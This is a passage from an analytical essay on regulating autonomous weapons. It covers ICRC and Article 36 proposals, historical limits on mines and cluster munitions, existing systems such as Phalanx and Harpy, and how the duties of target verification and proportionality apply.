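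The ICRC's most recent effort concerns the limit on targets. Earlier drafts of the text under discussion in Geneva restricted autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature, but the draft report of July 2026 does not. In August the ICRC asked governments to restore the restriction. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) calls the restriction necessary, though it describes the rest of the draft as a good enough basis for starting negotiations.

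Article 36 bases similar limits on the target profile. Every weapon of this kind needs a profile, so rules about profiles will not go out of date when the technology changes. The organisation suggests prohibiting profiles that change while the weapon is in use, and requiring users to know what else matches the profile besides the intended target. Users should also be barred from relying on the weapon to recognise and spare civilians. These rules would apply in addition to limits on area and time, because those limits give a commander the opportunity to know enough about the surroundings but do not provide the knowledge itself.

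Article 36 proposes either forbidding a weapon's use where civilian and military objects that match its target profile are mixed, or requiring the user to keep civilians out. Cranes and radars both match the profile of the twelve munitions, so under this rule their release would be unlawful unless somebody first cleared the area. The ICRC's restriction on target types would allow the release, because radars are military by nature, and only the requirement that civilians be absent would stop it. Article 36's rule deals better with this case because it depends on what the sensor matches. The ICRC's target rule is better for the borrowed lorry, where the profile may work perfectly but the vehicle's legal status has changed.

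### Weapons that target people

Both organisations want to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC proposes to ban any that are designed or used so as to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine. It would also ban any with a target profile that represents people in some other way.

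Apart from landmines, autonomous weapons that target people do not seem to be in use yet. Al-Monitor (2026) reported in August that, according to experts, there was no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting humans. But some existing weapons are close to doing so: remote-controlled sentry guns at some borders and bases already pick out human targets by themselves. The ICRC reported in 2021 that users still had to authorise each use of force, although manufacturers had offered versions that did not require authorisation.

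The legal argument is that a person's status depends on things that a profile cannot capture. It is unlawful to attack soldiers who are surrendering or defenceless because of wounds or sickness. The ICRC points out that a soldier laying down a rifle and one about to shoulder it may look much the same to a sensor. Even people disagree about some signals. Canada and the United States take a white flag to mean a wish to negotiate, while Belgium and France take it to mean surrender. A person's status can also change within seconds, after the commander's only assessment.

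Article 36 puts more weight on a moral argument. A weapon that targets people reduces them to data points and kills them for producing certain sensor readings, which the organisation considers dehumanising for soldiers and civilians alike. It also worries that someone could build a target profile that treats all military-age males as combatants. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the US government did this when counting the dead in drone strike zones, unless intelligence later proved otherwise, though an aide to the US president called this a "wild oversimplification".

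The ICRC adds that a person may decide not to shoot even when shooting would be lawful. A machine process removes that possibility.

One objection is that the law allows soldiers to kill enemy soldiers, and artillery shells cannot detect surrender either. An autonomous gun in a fenced strip between two front lines, where no civilian can go, could hardly confuse civilians with soldiers. Article 36 accepts that existing law might permit a weapon that targets people in such a place, though it notes that states have not explicitly agreed even on that. It replies that wounded soldiers would still have no protection from the weapon, and that the moral problem would remain.

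The comparison with artillery is weakest for large numbers of weapons. A barrage hits an area and then stops, whereas a swarm that looks for people would go on to find anyone still there, including the wounded. The ICRC argues that this could violate the ban on fighting so as to leave no survivors. The legal case is much less clear for a single gun in a fenced strip, and the ICRC says only that it is "difficult to envisage" realistic combat situations without a significant risk of violations. The case for a complete ban therefore also needs either the moral argument or the prediction that such weapons would not stay in the fenced strip. The ICRC makes this prediction too, as it expects police forces, armed groups and criminals to get hold of them.

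The proposed ban would also draw a somewhat awkward line between people and vehicles. It would not cover a munition whose target profile represents a tank, although a strike on the tank will probably kill the crew, even if they are climbing out to surrender. The ICRC acknowledges that its ethical concerns apply to every autonomous weapon that endangers people, and says that they are most acute where people are the target. The line can be defended on practical grounds, because a tank's status changes less often than a person's, and most states already draw it by banning anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines.

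### What the limits cost

The limits take away some of the advantages that proponents seek from autonomous weapons. The ICRC reports that proponents want faster reactions and resistance to jamming, but also want to deny an area to the enemy without keeping soldiers there, and to use more weapons than they have operators. A radar crew can hide in a barn for 30 minutes more easily than for two hours, and twelve munitions can overwhelm a defence that would stop three. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, concedes that this military value is hard to forgo but argues that the strategic and ethical risks outweigh it. The false-match calculation cannot settle whether they do, because it does not measure the value of destroying a radar.

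A single fixed number for all weapons would also suit some settings badly, though neither the ICRC nor Article 36 proposes one. A ship's gun capped at three engagements could not fire at a fourth missile, and over open water there may be nobody for the cap to protect. For a munition over a town, even one strike may be too many. The ICRC asks for a limit on engagements without saying how many, and Article 36 prefers general principles for now.

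That flexibility again lets a confident commander choose generous limits. An army could reduce the problem by setting maximum values for each weapon and type of terrain after testing. The commander on the day could tighten these limits but not loosen them. The maximum values would still be somewhat arbitrary, but people would have chosen them before they had a target in mind.

In January 2021 General John Murray, the head of US Army Futures Command, said that a human may have to make the first decision when defending against a drone swarm, but that he was not sure any human could keep up with one (Defense One, 2021). This counts against rules that rely on supervision and makes limits set before activation more important, because those limits do not require a human to keep up.

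The restriction to military objectives by nature would limit some armies more than others. If an enemy had no tanks or radars and moved its fighters and ammunition in ordinary pickup trucks, an autonomous weapon could lawfully attack almost nothing. The ICRC would presumably accept this, since civilians drive the same trucks. Soldiers could still attack the pickups with weapons whose user chooses the specific vehicle.

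The most serious objection to these limits is that they could prevent strikes that would have harmed fewer civilians than the alternative. Article 36 reports that the United Kingdom told the government experts in 2019 that new technology offered smaller warheads and higher precision for use in towns. A commander who is not allowed to send a small munition to look for a radar might instead shell the wood where it was last seen.

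The ICRC replies that autonomy makes attacks less precise, because the user knows less about what the weapon will hit, and when and where. This conflates the weapon's accuracy with how much the user knows about the strike in advance. A munition can reliably hit the object it selects even when its user has little idea which object that will be. A munition that finds a radar after it has moved may well be more precise, in the ordinary sense, than a shell aimed at the radar's old position.

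The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) offers another reply, observing that today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts have brought widespread devastation rather than better outcomes for civilians. This is a reason to distrust manufacturers' promises, but it does not show that autonomous weapons caused the devastation or that there would have been less without them.

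A better reply is that limits on autonomy do not stop anyone from using accurate seekers and small warheads, as the ICRC also points out. The same munition can find the radar, send a picture and wait for a person to approve the strike. The objection then applies only where approval is impossible because the enemy is jamming the link or there is no time. In those cases a strict limit might lead to a worse attack with an older weapon. The ICRC gives no figures on how often that would happen.

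## Numerical limits in older treaties and weapons

States agreed to numerical limits for drifting sea mines in 1907, landmines in 1996 and cluster munitions in 2008, all of which strike without a human decision at the moment of impact. The figures limit different things, and none of the treaties limits the size of a whole operation.

### One hour for drifting mines

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them. Hundreds drifted into the open sea because they had broken loose or had never been anchored. Higgins, in *The Hague Peace Conferences and Other International Conferences*, quotes a Chinese delegate's estimate that such mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians, many of them on fishing boats and small coastal vessels.

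In response, the eighth Hague Convention of 1907 restricted mines and torpedoes. According to the text published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, it forbids laying unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after whoever laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes once they have missed. The one-hour rule limits time, while the torpedo rule is closer to a limit on number, since a torpedo gets one attempt and must not stay in the water as a mine.

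The one-hour limit was a compromise. Britain wanted to ban unanchored mines completely, and Italy proposed allowing them for an hour. The Italian naval delegate argued that mines were a cheap defence for weak navies, and that dropping them might save a ship from a stronger pursuer. Chatham House's *International Law Applicable to Naval Mines* (2014), a summary of a legal experts' workshop, likewise says the limit was meant to give warships time to escape while protecting innocent shipping.

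Nobody seems to have calculated the one-hour limit, but it keeps the mines active long enough to threaten a pursuer without letting them drift far. A pursuer at 20 knots covers 20 nautical miles in an hour, so it will reach the mines well before they switch off, while a mine drifting at two knots moves only two nautical miles. A German admiral still objected that an hour was useless to a weak force that was fleeing.

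Proposed limits on area were less successful. A draft would have kept mines within three nautical miles of the coast, or ten off naval ports. Higgins reports that delegates approved these limits by small majorities, 15 to 11 in one vote, but later dropped them because they lacked an absolute majority. The only remnant is a ban on laying mines off enemy coasts and ports with the "sole object" of intercepting commercial shipping. Higgins points out that a navy can avoid this ban by claiming another purpose.

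The one-hour limit had little legal force at first. The Convention applies only if every state fighting in the war has joined it, and Haines concludes in *1907 Hague Convention VIII* (2014) that it has never strictly applied in any war since. States whose mines could not meet the rule had to convert them "as soon as possible", with no deadline. In September 1914, floating mines laid by Austria reportedly destroyed several Italian fishing boats in the Adriatic. There seem to be no figures on how often mines built to the one-hour rule failed to switch off.

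The rule has lasted despite these weaknesses. The Chatham House summary treats the Convention as customary law that binds all states, although the Convention covers only contact mines and torpedoes. Plotnikov's *International Law on Naval Mines*, which draws lessons from the war in Ukraine, also describes the Convention and custom as the existing rules.

### Thirty and 120 days for landmines

The CCW's amended mines protocol, *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), contains the two mechanisms that the ICRC later proposed for autonomous weapons. These are self-destruction and, as a back-up, self-deactivation, which takes effect when a battery or other essential part runs out.

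The Protocol's Technical Annex allows no more than 10% of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days of being laid. With the back-up self-deactivation feature, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. These limits apply to anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery, and to hand-laid ones unless soldiers fence, mark and monitor the area.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may still be intact after 30 days and up to ten may still work after 120. So if self-destruction fails for the full 10%, the back-up has to disable 99% of the remaining mines. These limits improve on the Hague rule, which sets a time limit but no tolerated failure rate, so it gives no standard for testing a design.

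Negotiators seem to have had existing mines in mind. The longest self-destruction setting on American scatterable mines was 15 days, so they already met the 30-day limit. The Protocol also lets states defer some of the technical requirements.

Those American mines performed far worse in the field than specified. US forces scattered about 118,000 of them in the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon claimed that only one in 10,000 would fail to self-destruct, or about 12 in total. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office reported that a clearance contractor had found well over a thousand in one sector of Kuwait alone. That is roughly a hundred times the Pentagon's figure, though still only about 1% of the mines used and well within the Protocol's 10%. Most were probably inert when found because their batteries had run out, but clearance workers cannot safely assume that.

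The Protocol sets a much shorter limit for mines that throw fragments in an arc of less than 90 degrees. Soldiers may use these without a fence for up to 72 hours, if the mines are right next to the unit that laid them and people watch the area to keep civilians out. Of the mine rules, this seems the closest to supervision of an autonomous weapon, because it combines a time limit with human presence.

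Scattered anti-vehicle mines have no numerical limit. They need self-destruction or self-neutralisation and a back-up only "to the extent feasible", and the back-up should disable the mine once it no longer serves its military purpose. Ten years later, a negotiating paper published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, still listed the "active life" of these mines among the most controversial issues, so agreeing on a number for one kind of mine evidently did not make it easy to agree on one for another.

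### Five tests for cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller explosive devices called submunitions. The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans these weapons and defines them, with some exceptions, as munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kg each.

One exception matters for autonomous weapons. Article 2(2)(c), which British legislation reproduces under *definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010), exempts a munition that passes all of these tests:

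| Test | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Number of strikes per munition |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | Indirectly, how many fit into one munition |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Target |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Time, but without a figure |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Time, but without a figure |

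The stated purpose is to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the dangers of unexploded submunitions. That explains the kinds of test, but not the thresholds of ten submunitions and 4 kg, which were probably chosen to separate weapons that already existed. European sensor-fuzed artillery shells carry two submunitions of more than 4 kg each and pass. The American CBU-97 bomb also uses sensors to find vehicles, but it releases 40 warheads, each weighing less than 4 kg.

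Sensor-fuzed submunitions are autonomous weapons, since they detect and strike a vehicle with no further human action. A disarmament treaty has therefore made an autonomous capability, finding a target by sensor, one of the conditions for exemption from a ban. Autonomy does not always make a weapon worse for civilians. A pair of submunitions that each search for one vehicle is surely less dangerous to them than a bomb that scatters hundreds of grenades over a field.

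But the target test is weak. It requires a "target object" and does not mention military objectives, so a submunition designed to pick out one vehicle could pass even if it could not distinguish a tank from a tractor. The numerical limit also applies to each munition rather than to the whole attack. Six guns firing three shells each, with two submunitions per shell, can deliver 36 strikes in one fire mission while each shell stays well below the limit of nine.

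The Convention sets no maximum failure rate, and experience in Lebanon suggests why negotiators might have distrusted one. The M85, a small submunition with a self-destruct fuze, had failed in roughly 1% of cases in tests. After Israel used it in Lebanon in 2006, investigators working with Norwegian People's Aid, a mine-clearance group, put the rate at about 10%. The M85 weighs far less than 4 kg, so the Convention prohibits it regardless of its failure rate. No comparable figure seems to be public for the sensor-fuzed shells that the Convention permits.

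A commander relying on a test result should worry about a tenfold difference in failure rates between the test range and the battlefield, even though a fuze that fails to explode is a different fault from software that mistakes a crane for a radar. If the false-match rate in the earlier calculation rose from 1% to 10% per look, the expected number of civilian machines wrongly matched would rise from 2.4 to about 21, more than the twelve munitions could strike.

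### Limits built into existing weapons

Phalanx has an effective range of roughly 1.5 km, which a missile flying at 300 metres per second crosses in five seconds, so each engagement is short. Firing 75 rounds a second, Phalanx empties its magazine of about 1,550 rounds in around 20 seconds.

The US Army uses a land-based version, C-RAM, to shoot down rockets and mortar shells fired at bases. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on an expert meeting, includes a speaker's account of how it works. The commander decides when to activate the system and can switch it off. Its computer calculates engagement zones from constantly updated civilian and friendly flight paths. This is better than a fixed boundary because the permitted area changes with the traffic. Rounds that miss destroy themselves in the air, much as the 1907 rule requires torpedoes to become harmless after missing.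 The speaker said the system ran only for limited periods and nobody had reported harm to bystanders in 11 years.

Not every air-defence weapon has that record. Another speaker acknowledged that Israel's Iron Dome had misidentified friendly aircraft as threats, and American Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003. Because such systems have a longer range, they encounter more aircraft that are not attacking anyone.

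The main limit on sensor-fuzed shells is the size of their search area. BONUS, a 155 mm artillery shell, releases two submunitions that spin as they fall and scan the ground for armoured vehicles. The manufacturer advertises a search area of up to 32,000 square metres for each, or 0.064 square kilometres for the pair. If lookalikes were as common as in the twelve-munition example, only about one shell in 26 would have a lookalike in its search area. The gun crew also has to know roughly where the vehicles are before firing, whereas operators can launch a loitering munition to find them.

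The Harpy NG, a newer version of the Harpy, has a much looser time limit. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes a description of it as staying in the air for up to nine hours over an area that a person has designated. It carries one warhead and attacks radars.

| System | Target type | Area | Duration | Engagements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Incoming missiles, found by radar | About 1.5 km around the gun | Short periods under threat | Several, until the magazine is empty |
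| BONUS shell | Armoured vehicles, found by heat and shape | Up to 0.064 km² | Seconds | At most 2 |
| Harpy NG | Radars, found by their emissions | Set by the user, within the munition's range | Up to 9 hours | 1 |
| Twelve munitions in the example | Radars, found partly by outline | 100 km² | 2 hours | Up to 12 |

In each existing weapon, tighter limits offset a loose one. Phalanx can engage several targets, but only close to the gun and only if they behave like missiles. The Harpy NG can search for hours, but it strikes only once, and only at something that transmits like a radar. The hypothetical release has fairly loose limits in every column. Although its time limit is two hours, compared with the Harpy's nine, the release would probably endanger more civilian objects because a radar's outline is much less distinctive than its signal.

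The same pattern holds for Trophy, which protects armoured vehicles by firing small metal balls at incoming rockets. A speaker at the ICRC's meeting said that crews normally leave it on for a whole journey, which may take hours. But it fires only if its computer predicts that a munition will hit the vehicle. A single time limit for all autonomous weapons would therefore restrict some relatively safe ones and allow more dangerous ones.

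### A mine waits, an autonomous weapon searches

The United States has cited anti-tank mines as a precedent for activating a weapon without a particular target in mind. If mines are a precedent, the rules that limit them deserve some weight too. But the comparison is weaker because the Protocol's numerical limits do not cover scattered anti-vehicle mines.

A more basic problem with the comparison is that a mine stays where soldiers put it, or drifts slowly, and harms people who come to it, while a loitering munition searches an area for targets. Someone who stays at home all day is fairly safe from a mine in the road, but not from a munition that mistakes the tractor in the yard for a radar vehicle. Fences, warning signs and maps work for minefields because the danger has a fixed place, whereas a fence for a searching weapon would have to surround the entire search area.

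The figures therefore cannot be applied directly to autonomous weapons. A mine drifting at two knots travels just under 4 km in its permitted hour. A munition flying at 200 km/h covers that distance in a little over a minute. Thirty days is perhaps tolerable for a mine in a fenced field, but would be far too long for a weapon that searches. A speaker at the ICRC's meeting said mobility was a main reason future autonomous weapons would be hard to predict, since a moving weapon meets a more varied environment.

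The treaty limits also address a different failure. Self-destruction and self-deactivation stop a weapon from remaining dangerous after it is no longer useful, but they do not prevent a working weapon from attacking the wrong object in its first minute. An autonomous munition also needs these mechanisms, because it may crash with a live warhead, but they cannot replace limits on what it may attack and where.

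Some of the drafting is worth copying. The Hague limit of one hour starts when the person who laid the mine loses control of it. Italy had first proposed starting it when the mine was laid. A similar rule for a munition with a radio link could allow a longer search under supervision and end it soon after the link fails. The rule would not suit a fire-and-forget munition, because control ends at launch and the whole search would have to fit within the short period. The landmine rules also usefully state a permitted failure rate alongside the time limit. The rates observed in Kuwait and Lebanon suggest that this rate should be measured in realistic conditions and checked again after use.

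Naval law also shows the risk of replacing one limit with another. According to the Chatham House summary, mines that can tell targets apart should be programmed to attack only legitimate ones, and so need not become inactive if they break loose. That is reasonable if the mine recognises warships reliably, but if its software confuses a certain ferry with a warship, a mine with no time limit can keep making that mistake until its battery dies.

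## Verifying targets the operator has not seen

Software that distinguishes warships from ferries does part of a job that the law gives to people. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that "the objectives to be attacked" are military, that they have no special protection, such as that given to hospitals, and that no other rule in the Protocol forbids attacking them.

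The duty to verify targets is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. The objectives of an attack are specific objects, such as one radar vehicle at the edge of a wood, but the commander has only a target profile when activating the weapon. So either the commander verifies a whole class of objects in an area beforehand, or the weapon does some of the verifying, or nobody verifies the object that the weapon hits.

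### What "feasible" demands

The commander must do everything "feasible" to verify a target. Nobody can check a vehicle that has not been found yet, so perhaps this duty does not apply to it.

The drafting history gives this argument a little support. One version of the 1973 draft would have required attackers to "ensure" that they had identified their objectives as military. Sari recounts that the British delegation objected to this absolute obligation as unrealistic, and the diplomats agreed to require only what was feasible. A commander who checks carefully but is still wrong has therefore not breached the duty to verify. States generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, considering both humanitarian and military factors. The military factors include the danger to scouts and competing demands for reconnaissance aircraft.

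But the commander made the check impossible by choosing this weapon. The ICRC holds that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify omitting a precaution that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a drone with a camera and an operator could have found and checked the same radar, the commander may have to use the drone. Sari disagrees with the ICRC about much else but accepts a similar rule that, other things being equal, people must do the checking if they feasibly can and would do it more reliably than the machine.

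According to the commentary on the 1973 draft, an attack is also barred when the attacker has no information at all about the existence or whereabouts of a military objective. This fits poorly with launching a Harpy at radars whose location nobody knows. But a commander who knows that enemy radars are operating somewhere in the area has some information, so the commentary probably rules out only launches made merely in the hope of finding a target.

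It is less clear how certain the commander has to be, and national military manuals differ widely, as Sari shows. Norway allows an attack if the object is more likely than not a lawful target, while France and Spain require "reasonable certainty". Britain gives a possible target the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". The United States requires a good-faith belief not based on "mere speculation". A 1987 ICRC commentary is far stricter and calls for more information even if the doubt is slight, which many lawyers consider unrealistic in war.

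Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold of certainty, because the certainty needed depends on the military advantage and on the risk that a misidentification would create. That seems right, but an engineer who has to program a threshold still has no number to use. Bruun and colleagues point out that the law doesn't set a maximum failure rate either.

### When a class and an area are enough

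In Sari's view, a commander cannot meet the duty to verify targets by verifying a whole class in advance, because the duty applies to the specific object. Classifying mobile rocket launchers as military does not establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or a lorry. Courts have taken the same approach. In the case of Pavle Strugar, which concerned the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. They looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

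This is a good argument against relying on a class alone, but a class combined with an area can be a much stronger basis for verification. If a commander knows that the only objects in a stretch of sea that match the target profile are enemy warships, then whatever the weapon strikes will be an enemy warship, and the commander does not need to know which one. Dubrovnik was full of civilians, so the judgment is less relevant to a stretch of sea that has none.

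A warship far from shipping lanes is close to the ideal case for verifying an unseen target. It is a military objective by nature, few other objects are nearby, and most of those look different to a sensor. The main remaining danger is attacking a neutral warship, which may match a broad warship profile as well as an enemy one does. The commander therefore needs either a narrower profile or reliable information about where neutral ships are.

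A vehicle near a village is much harder to verify. Tractors, lorries and buses come and go, and some may match the target profile. Even with a good weapon, the commander can then be quite uncertain about what it will hit, because that depends on what is in the area as well as on the software.

In the earlier calculation, which uses invented figures, the munitions wrongly match about 2.4 civilian machines on average and find 94% of the radars. With ten radars in the area, they should make about 9.4 correct matches, and 80% of all matches will be radars. With only two, they should make about 1.9 correct matches, and the share falls to 44%.

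The software is equally good in both areas, yet the first release would meet Norway's standard of "more likely than not" and the second would fail it. A test report on the munition could not show this difference, because it depends on how many radars and lookalikes are in each area. Someone has to estimate those numbers, and if the estimate is poor, specifying a class of target and an area is not enough to verify the targets.

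Passing this test only shows that the weapon will hit the right kind of object. A tank in a village street may be unmistakable, but a strike on it can still kill a family in a nearby house.

### How fast the assessment ages

Armies normally verify a target more than once. The British manual requires constant review of target lists, and Sari cites its example of a headquarters that is no longer a military objective once the formation has moved elsewhere. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting an object on an approved list does not fulfil the duty to verify it. The ICRC wants information to be kept up to date until launch and, where feasible, during the attack. It adds that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own.

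Some participants at the SIPRI workshop wanted human judgements to be "reasonably temporally proximate" to an attack. The United States and the United Kingdom, according to Bruun and colleagues, think people can exercise judgement earlier if the technology and the circumstances allow, but how much earlier is unresolved.

The question is hard to answer partly because some parts of an assessment go out of date much faster than others. A radar will still be a radar after two hours, but it may have moved. A radar vehicle that drives at 20 km/h can be anywhere within about 35 square kilometres after ten minutes, and within 314 after half an hour, more than three times the whole search area. The military advantage of destroying it can also change. If the purpose is to blind the radars while aircraft fly past, destroying one after the aircraft have returned to base may achieve much less.

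A simple model shows how much the setting matters. Suppose events that would change the commander's assessment happen independently, on average once every T hours. The chance that the assessment still holds after t hours is then e^(−t/T). The values of T in the table are invented.

| Setting | One relevant change every | After 10 minutes | After 70 minutes | After 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sea | 10 days | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% |
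| Thinly populated countryside | 6 hours | 97% | 82% | 72% |
| Village on a main road | 1 hour | 85% | 31% | 14% |

On these figures, two hours is a short time at sea, but ten minutes is already risky in a village. In practice, changes come in clusters, such as when shelling starts and everyone flees at once, so an assessment may stay accurate for an hour and then become unreliable within minutes.

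The weapon's sensors can keep part of the human assessment up to date. A munition that homes on radar emissions detects until the last moment whether the radar is transmitting, but it cannot detect a bus that has stopped beside the radar. How long the assessment stays valid therefore depends mostly on how quickly the things the weapon cannot sense may change.

### Dividing the work between people and machine

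If the commander cannot finish the verification in advance, the weapon might complete it. Sari works out this possibility in most detail, by splitting verification into four tasks:

- gathering information about a possible target
- judging how reliable the information is
- deciding whether the target is a military objective under the law
- confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that the other steps were about, which Sari calls individuation

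A planned NATO strike divides these tasks into several stages. Analysts find and describe a possible target, others check the intelligence, and a headquarters validates the target as lawful, sometimes weeks before the strike. But the headquarters validates a target folder, which may no longer match what is on the ground. To complete the verification, the people carrying out the attack must positively identify the object immediately beforehand, by sight or with electronic equipment.

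When an autonomous weapon is activated, no one has yet taken this last step, however carefully the headquarters has worked. The weapon must at least single out the particular target. If a person did that, the person would have selected the target, and the weapon would no longer be autonomous.

Sari compares two configurations to see how much else the machine takes over from the operator. One is modelled on the Harpy, which compares radar emissions with a stored library of hostile signatures, dives at a radar that matches and breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting. The other is modelled on the SPICE-250, a guided bomb made by the Israeli company Rafael, whose software learns what a type of target looks like. Operators normally assign each SPICE-250 a particular target. Sari imagines a freer use in which the weapon searches an area for both air-defence vehicles and self-propelled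 guns, ranks what it finds and divides its attack among them.

| Task | Modelled on the Harpy | Modelled on the SPICE-250, in the freer use |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People compile the signature library; the weapon detects emissions | People build the target profiles; the weapon searches with an optical sensor |
| Judging reliability | People set the required certainty; the weapon compares signals with the library | People set the required certainty; the weapon classifies objects by learned features |
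| Legal decision | People, for the whole class, before launch | People, for each class, before launch |
| Individuation | The weapon, from the emission itself | The weapon, from learned features, followed by tracking until impact |

People make the legal decision in both columns, but the machine does more in the second. The Harpy recognises a hostile radar by its emission, which defines the class. The other weapon relies on visual features that are only correlated with being a military vehicle, so its reliability depends on how strong that correlation is. It must also track the chosen vehicle until it strikes, whereas the Harpy dives as soon as it has a match. If the software can adjust its own profiles or thresholds in use, it may begin to change the legal decision that people made.

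The twelve munitions in the earlier example resemble the second configuration more than the first, because they recognise radars partly by outline.

### Must a person make the legal assessment?

Sari's conclusion conflicts with the position of the ICRC, which wants people to determine whether an attack is lawful. The ICRC accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks, but not that they can decide whether an object is a military objective. In a later edition from 2026, which Sari quotes, the ICRC writes that such determinations "cannot be delegated to machine processes".

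Sari doubts that anyone can separate the technical from the legal so cleanly. Deciding whether a signal matches a library closely enough is partly a legal act, because it does some of the verification the law requires. The larger objection is that if only people may verify targets, and nobody can verify a particular object before activation, then every use of an autonomous weapon is unlawful. A few scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states do not. Sari therefore gives up the premise that only people may verify targets.

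The wording of Article 57 does not clearly require the opposite choice. It addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack" but does not list the instruments they may use. Sari also thinks software can apply the rule that an object is presumed civilian in case of doubt, by holding fire whenever its confidence is below a set level. In some circumstances a machine could even perform all four tasks, but only if it verified targets to the legal standard that applies to people and the military benefit of relying on it outweighed the likely humanitarian harm.

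The ICRC can answer the dilemma because it asks the commander to make sure that every possible strike would be lawful, not to identify one object in advance. A person can do that in the stretch of sea where only enemy warships match the profile. The weapon still picks out the individual target, as Sari could point out, but its choice between two warships cannot make a lawful attack unlawful. The dilemma has more force where cranes stand among the radars, but the ICRC would not permit the weapon's release there.

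Sari's use of a confidence level is more questionable because it accounts only for uncertainty that the software detects. Software that has learned to confuse a certain drilling rig with a radar may assign high confidence to a wrong identification. A commander may also have a reason for doubt that no sensor on the munition could provide, such as a report that a construction company moved 20 rigs into the area that morning. Bruun and colleagues report that most of the workshop participants thought armies could program doubt into a weapon as an additional safeguard but should not use it to replace human evaluation.

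### Foreseeing the effects or trusting the machine

The ICRC asks commanders to understand, predict and explain what the weapon will do at the particular place and time of the attack. They need to know how its sensors work, what else matches its target profile, and how darkness, weather or enemy deception would affect it. The ICRC compares this to the need for a commander who uses a laser-guided bomb to know that smoke can block the laser. Without such knowledge, the commander cannot tell whether good test results will carry over to this attack.

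The competing view puts more weight on performance. According to Bruun and colleagues, the United States and the United Kingdom see nothing in the rules that prevents heavy reliance on machines, as long as the use of force still reflects human decisions and people remain accountable. A few states and experts would also allow a weapon to calculate elements of the expected civilian harm and military advantage. The humanitarian argument for this view is that if software misidentified fewer vehicles than a tired gunner does, insisting on the gunner would lead to more civilian deaths.

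But someone would have to give the software numbers for things that people usually leave vague, such as how much civilian harm is acceptable to destroy a radar. Good average performance also does not predict what will happen in a particular area, as the comparison of ten radars with two showed. The argument from performance is strongest when a machine and a gunner look at the same object in the same conditions, and weaker when the machine searches an area that nobody has studied.

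According to the SIPRI workshop, states seem to agree that people may use autonomous functions to inform, support and partly carry out their legal judgements, but only within limits. Participants gave four reasons for the limits: some rules explicitly address people, nobody can hold a machine accountable, some judgements depend too much on context for technical indicators to capture them, and unlimited reliance would offend the "principles of humanity" that the law also protects. They disagreed about where the limits are, and some thought that the present ones are technical rather than legal, in which case better software would remove them.

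There was also broad agreement that users need some knowledge of the weapon and its surroundings, without needing to know how its programmers wrote the code. Bruun and colleagues list what participants thought a user should know:

- which categories of people or objects the weapon could strike in its area and period of operation
- what will influence whether and when it strikes
- which features of the environment could affect it
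- how and when the user can intervene
- what bears on whether the attack is lawful
- the risks of error, malfunction and misidentification

The list includes whatever the weapon could hit other than the particular object, so the commander of the twelve munitions would have to know about the cranes.

States and experts seem to agree that a mistake that causes harm is not a violation if nobody intended or foresaw it and the attacker took enough care, though how much care is enough remains unsettled. This can hardly excuse every strike on a crane mistaken for a radar. A commander who expects the munitions to mistake two or three civilian machines for radars has foreseen those mistakes, even without knowing which machines they will be.

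### A radar beside a clinic

Suppose the twelve munitions have been searching for 70 minutes when a radar vehicle parks 30 m from a clinic. One munition finds the vehicle. A strike would destroy the radar and probably kill ten patients and staff.

The munition has recognised the vehicle correctly, and the vehicle is still a military objective, so the narrow duty to verify the target does not rule out the attack. But the expected civilian harm has changed, so the rule on proportionality and the duty to minimise harm now matter most. The enemy may be breaking the law by parking there, but the attacker still has duties to the people in the clinic.

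If the clinic was on the map, the ICRC's approach fairly clearly required the commander to ensure before launch that any strike beside it would be lawful, because mobile radars can move close to it. The obvious way is to exclude the clinic from the search area. A circle with a radius of 300 m covers only 0.28 of the 100 square kilometres, and even ten such circles would cover less than 3%, so it would be hard to argue that this was not feasible. If the software cannot exclude a circle, the commander has to choose a different area or weapon, or not launch. The ICRC also wants a person to be able to intervene wherever that is feasible, and anyone watching would have to stop the strike if the harm now looked excessive.

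The view that accepts heavy reliance on machines requires that the weapon work dependably within its profile and area, and that the commander assess in good faith the information available at activation. The commander would still have to take feasible precautions, which should lead to the same circle. The views differ if excluding the clinic is not feasible. A commander might then estimate a one in twenty chance of a strike beside it that would kill ten people, an expected loss of half a life, and compare this with the advantage expected from the whole release. The ICRC would not allow the commander to discount the deaths by their probability. If the strike is a realistic possibility, it must be lawful with all ten deaths counted.

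On Sari's account, the proportionality rule applies only once the munition has selected the vehicle. The commander remains responsible and must have arranged for one of three things to happen at that point:

- The munition sends what its sensors have found to a person, who makes the assessment. This takes time and needs a working radio link.
- The munition makes the assessment itself, which Sari considers beyond current AI.
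- The munition breaks off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This is easier to program, but it would rule out many lawful strikes.

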